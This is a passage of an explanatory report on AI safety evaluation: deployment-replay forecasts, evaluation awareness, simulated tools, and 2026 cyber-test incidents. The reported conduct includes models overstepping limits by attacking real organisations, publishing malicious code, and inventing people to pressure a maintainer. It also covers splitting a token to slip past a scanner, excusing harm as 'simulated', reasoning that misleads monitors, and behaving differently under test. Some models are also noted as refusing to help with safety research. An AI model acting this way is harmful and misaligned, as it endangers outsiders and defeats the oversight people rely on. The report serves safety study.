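A forecast can go wrong because the test set-up differs from the real service, or because people's conversations change after the release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations after its release. Suppose the original forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 24. The set-up accounts for a factor of 2, since the 12 and the 24 come from the same kind of conversation. The change in conversations accounts for the factor of 1.2 between the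 10 and the 12, which come from the same set-up, and multiplying the two factors gives the full error of 2.4. The two errors can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

The set-up caused most of the largest errors, including the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the software the real service uses. They have since corrected this.

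This is encouraging, because software is easier to fix than a wrong guess about how users will change. But GPT-5.4 was a modest change from GPT-5.2, and the real counts came from the second and third weeks after release. Conversations could change much more as people slowly learn to use a model differently, or if they get a completely new tool. Rates also often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of that variation. The researchers therefore suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

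Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still accurate enough to distinguish rare from common misbehaviour.

### Whether a model can tell it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it makes this judgement would pass its tests and then misbehave in use. Language models can often recognise a test from its wording. Driving simulators have the same problem only if the car's software can detect them.

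Williams and colleagues showed whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was a test or real use. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and 98.9 to 100% of those from standard evaluations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or wanting help with homework.

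The two figures of about 5% are close partly because a replayed conversation is a real one with a new last reply. Using real conversations is the method's main advantage over invented test prompts. The researchers also looked for signs of awareness in the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model reasoned about how it was being overseen in about 0.1% of both real and replayed conversations, but in 62 to 76% of tests designed to detect scheming or cheating.

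Models can behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found higher rates of awareness in GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

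But models sometimes behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. True and false descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions. A tester therefore needs to find out what a model thinks the test is measuring, as well as whether it suspects a test.

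### Realistic scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute

Replays can cover only situations that users have already brought up. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had to invent a situation for *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, which tested whether a model working inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they studied the tools and requests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and built an imitation of it. Another language model played the user and produced the tools' responses.

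The researchers first checked the imitation on ordinary work. They summarised tasks that their own staff had given the real Claude Code, ran them in the imitation, and asked models which of two records came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task offered an opportunity for sabotage, the models could identify the test. Their reasoning often described the situation as unusually sensitive.

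Souly and colleagues distinguish test awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from test awareness caused by the task itself. They had mostly removed the environmental clues, and they argue that the remaining awareness may do little harm because a model given the same sensitive task in real use would probably suspect a test too. This is reasonable if such tasks occur in real use, but other information, such as live company records, might show the model that the task is real.

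They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, though two often refused to help with the research. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught. OpenAI's method uses real conversations instead, but very few ordinary users ask ChatGPT to retrain its successor, so the method has few chances to detect this kind of sabotage.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

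Replaying a chat requires only text, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files and services that may have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would risk the damage the test is supposed to prevent. In 2026, some agents acted on the real internet during tests.

OpenAI therefore had another language model play the tools. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a Codex agent based on GPT-5.4, and replayed the last part of each with GPT-5.5 as the agent. They gave the model that played the tools four kinds of help:

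- the original record, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical command;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually run many commands;
- a searchable collection of real commands and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real continuation and a simulated one side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help. With all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

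On average, this judge could not tell the difference. A better judge might be able to, and so might the agent under test. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the judge may have shared its blind spots.

A realistic response can also be wrong. Suppose the new agent tells a server to delete a backup, which the old agent never did. The simulator can't carry out the command and has no recorded response to copy, so it has to guess the result. "Permission denied" and "deleted" would both look real, but the agent's next step may depend on which response it gets. The original record helps least when the new agent does something the old one didn't, which is often what a safety tester most wants to see.

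Comparing misbehaviour rates is more informative. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use, though the differences were only just within the margins of error. This shows that the simulator works when it has access to the model's original records. The same check for GPT-5.5 would need counts of misbehaviour in real use after its release.

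### What the replay leaves out

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, since 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095. A tester would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

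Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate, as Feng and colleagues did with dangerous drivers. That would find rarer failures, but not those that depend on an ability the old model lacked. For example, someone who knew that the old model couldn't run a laboratory robot would have had no reason to ask it to.

The replay also stops after one reply. The researchers tried simulating more turns and saw no meaningful improvement, but this was a preliminary experiment on chats, and longer tasks may be different. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked alone for long periods and misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled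 them later. Each step could look acceptable on its own. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which is close to what Yue thought had happened to her agent. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these incidents.

Users can't react to the replies a new model gives in a replayed conversation. If the new model is warmer than the old one, people may confide in it more, come back more often and prompt replies that encourage dependence. The real rate for emotional reliance was three times the forecast, which fits this explanation, but a fault in the set-up could also have caused the gap.

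The graders also limit the method, because they count a reply as fabricating facts only if the model's chain of thought indicates that it knew the claim was false. If a model stops writing such thoughts down, the graders will miss the fabrication both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

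### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose adding a safety margin to failure rates from simulated tests of groups of AI agents, much as engineers often build a bridge to carry several times its expected load. If a failure occurs at rate p in simulation, the tester assumes a rate of n × p in real use, with a larger n when there is less reason to trust the simulation. Reid and colleagues don't say how large n should be.

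We can try out some values using OpenAI's published rates for GPT-5.4. This is a fairly easy test because a single chatbot answering real messages is simpler than a group of agents.

| Safety factor | Categories where the real rate was no higher than the multiplied forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 8 of 20 |
| 2 | 15 of 20 |
| 4 | 19 of 20 |
| 21 | 20 of 20 |

Multiplying the forecasts by 4 would still have underestimated calculator hacking, where the multiplied forecast would have been 6.8 and the real rate was 35.2. A developer could reasonably have chosen that factor from the earlier releases, because the worst underestimate among the nine kinds of forbidden content in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 was about fourfold.

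A margin of a factor of 21 covers every forecast error only because it was chosen after the results were known, and it makes the other forecasts almost useless. A developer who relied on forecasts with that margin might never release a model. For example, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would present uncertain information as certain in 339 of every 100,000 replies. Multiplying that by 21 gives about 7% of replies, but the actual rate was about 0.25%.

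Separate correction factors for each kind of misbehaviour would sometimes work better. The simulation underestimated harassment by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7 in three successive releases, so the first two would have corrected the third forecast well. For help with violent wrongdoing, the factors were 1.4, 4.0 and 1.0, so the first two would have been little help in correcting the third.

Multiplying a forecast of zero by a correction factor still gives zero, so if a failure never appears in 200,000 replayed replies, a tester can instead multiply the upper limit from the rule of three, which is 1.5 per 100,000. A factor of 4 raises this to 6 per 100,000, which might be acceptable for rude replies but not for dangerous ones. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures with adversarial tests, in which testers try to cause them. These tests can show that a dangerous failure is possible,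 but not how often it will happen.

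## Cyber tests of 2026 that reached the real internet

AI developers test how well their models can break into computers, partly to learn what criminals could do with the models. In a common test called *capture the flag*, an agent has to find hidden data on a practice network. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in released products, so the sandbox and the model's own training have to protect outsiders. In 2026, agents in two sets of these tests attacked real organisations and people. In one set, a configuration error had connected Anthropic's models to the internet, and in the other, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents access.

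### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access but did not list the systems it was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |
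| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and got into a security company's database | Simulated |

Two of the models had lost access to their targets. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally cut itself off and tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. The research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that run and gave the model a command for giving up without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its target.

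Anthropic announced three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search had missed some records, and the fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training, and found nothing else as serious.

### The UK institute's July test

UK AISI ran seven models on two practice networks, for 122 runs in total. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it therefore stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to.

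In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Some of the instructions were faulty and made the exercise look impossible by permitted means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried a forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

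The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Resetting a simulator would have erased these traces before the next run, but they stayed on the real internet. The 43 runs of Mythos 5 were therefore not independent trials, and 9 in 43 is only a rough estimate of how often a fresh agent would misbehave.

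### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had kept calling the internet a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said.

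When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each result that the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the record, they classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly described only 1% of them that way.

Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while the original model had a task to finish and had been told it had no internet access. Anyone who believed that would have had some reason to read an ambiguous sign as part of the exercise.

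Misplaced trust is a weaker explanation for the results of experiments in which Anthropic edited the evidence. The researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package, and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the system was real, or at least raised the possibility, rose from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the added signs.

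A line explicitly stating that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, the model looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Whether the environment was real or simulated therefore affected the model's behaviour once the evidence was unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It already said that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Adding a record of the company's long history barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% of replays to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read information. A firmer note from the operator stopped the behaviour completely.

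The timing of a reminder also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Yue thought her agent had lost her instruction when its software compressed the session. In these replays, the reminder was still in the text, but the model often continued.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK institute ran a similar experiment on their own incident. They edited the summary that the model received after such a compression, just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

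After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models also often attacked after saying, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap.

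One line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment, but 16 edits failed in the institute's. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had seen, while the institute put its edits in a summary of earlier work. The experiment with reminders suggests that position could explain much of the difference, although the two teams also replayed different attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues found further evidence of bias in the models' arguments about the maintainer. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use them too. If the models had been careless but unbiased, some of their errors should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

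Both teams started their replays partway through a run, when the model was already close to committing to an attack or carrying it out. The results are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to turn a model back at that point than of how often a fresh run would get that far.

### Replaying the incidents in simulation

Anthropic built simulated exercises that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, to see how often they would start an attack. Another AI system ran each exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The institute tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios of its own. The table shows the four models in both sets of results.

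| Model | Anthropic's test: any severely harmful action | Institute's test: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests. The rates for the two newest models differ greatly, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity. As with the robot simulators, these tests are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often each one will fail.

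A more basic problem with Anthropic's replication is that it cannot distinguish a model that detects simulations well and harms only imaginary people from one that calls every environment simulated. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had said that the environment or at least the people in it were fake, and in a simulation that is true.

Suppose a model calls its surroundings simulated in half of the simulated runs, does severe harm in 62% of those, and never does so otherwise. Its harm rate in the test is 31%, the same as Opus 5's. If it also calls half of equally tempting real situations simulated, it would do severe harm in 31% of them too. If it makes that mistake in only 2% of them, the rate would be about 1%. The replication contains no real situations, so it can't show which of these is true.

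To measure directly how often a model mistakes real systems for simulated ones, testers would have to give it an impossible hacking task on the real internet with its filters off, which would recreate the original problem. They could instead count how often a model calls real systems simulated in records of ordinary work. That would be much safer, but a model may make the mistake more often when it is struggling to finish a task.

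Models that suspect their own conduct is being tested can bias the results the other way, by behaving better than they would in use. This suspicion appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of the institute's runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models. The institute therefore can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement is real. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to better training, as XenoSpectrum notes in its comparison of the two analyses.

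GPT-6 Astra's behaviour was even harder to interpret. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the institute's runs, but in 89% of them it had correctly said that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5's behaviour supports this recommendation, since it attacked a real maintainer after saying that the maintainer was part of a simulation.

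### Whether training teaches models to assume simulation

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations or never let the model affect the real world. Anthropic suggests that models may therefore tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, a guess that would usually be right in training.

In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that the website or program was simulated. Most of these episodes came from a group of tasks on imitation websites, and design mistakes made some of those tasks impossible. In one episode, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

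But as training went on, the excuse fell from 0.65% to 0.14% of episodes in the kinds of task where it was concentrated. If training had been rewarding it, the rate should have risen. Late in training, Opus 5 also had a higher rate (0.21%) than Mythos 5, although Opus 5 showed much less biased reasoning in Anthropic's later tests.

These figures count only the episodes in which a model used simulation as an excuse. A model could also develop a habit of assuming simulation from the many harmless episodes in which the assumption was correct, which the figures exclude. A better test would train two copies of a model, one with many more tasks on real systems, and compare how they interpret ambiguous evidence. The hypothesis also can't explain all four incidents, because neither Opus 4.7 nor the Opus 4.6 version justified its attacks by calling the targets simulated.

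Anthropic found no single root cause, but it has better evidence about what helps. Some of its training tasks are impossible to complete legitimately, and on these it rewards a model only for accepting failure. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it extra training of this general kind. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Those scores come from simulated scenarios, so they have the same weakness as the replication.

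Before release, Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind. It chose the version without them because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a slight decline, within the normal variation between training runs. It now calls this choice a mistake.

### What the audits missed

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misconduct this severe. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It is also adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of turns. Mythos 5 published its package only after about 1,400 actions, so a test that stopped after a few hundred would have missed its worst behavior.

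Many safety teams read a model's reasoning to catch misconduct, but that reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One Anthropic monitor that reviews records after a run flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

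Anthropic has since added live monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has set conditions for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual filters, and made exercises with no permitted solution a standard part of its testing. The UK institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is adding live monitoring and checks that every exercise has a permitted solution. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute has also scanned about 40,000 older records for similar behaviour.

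Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whatever the models believed. But isolation also means testers have to imitate more of the internet, which gives a model more chances to notice that something is fake and makes its behaviour harder to interpret. The institute hopes to keep some realism by controlling precisely what agents can reach.

Both organisations have asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic also gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.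 METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents by early December 2026, so the main explanations still come from Anthropic, which trained Mythos 5, and the institute that gave the model internet access.
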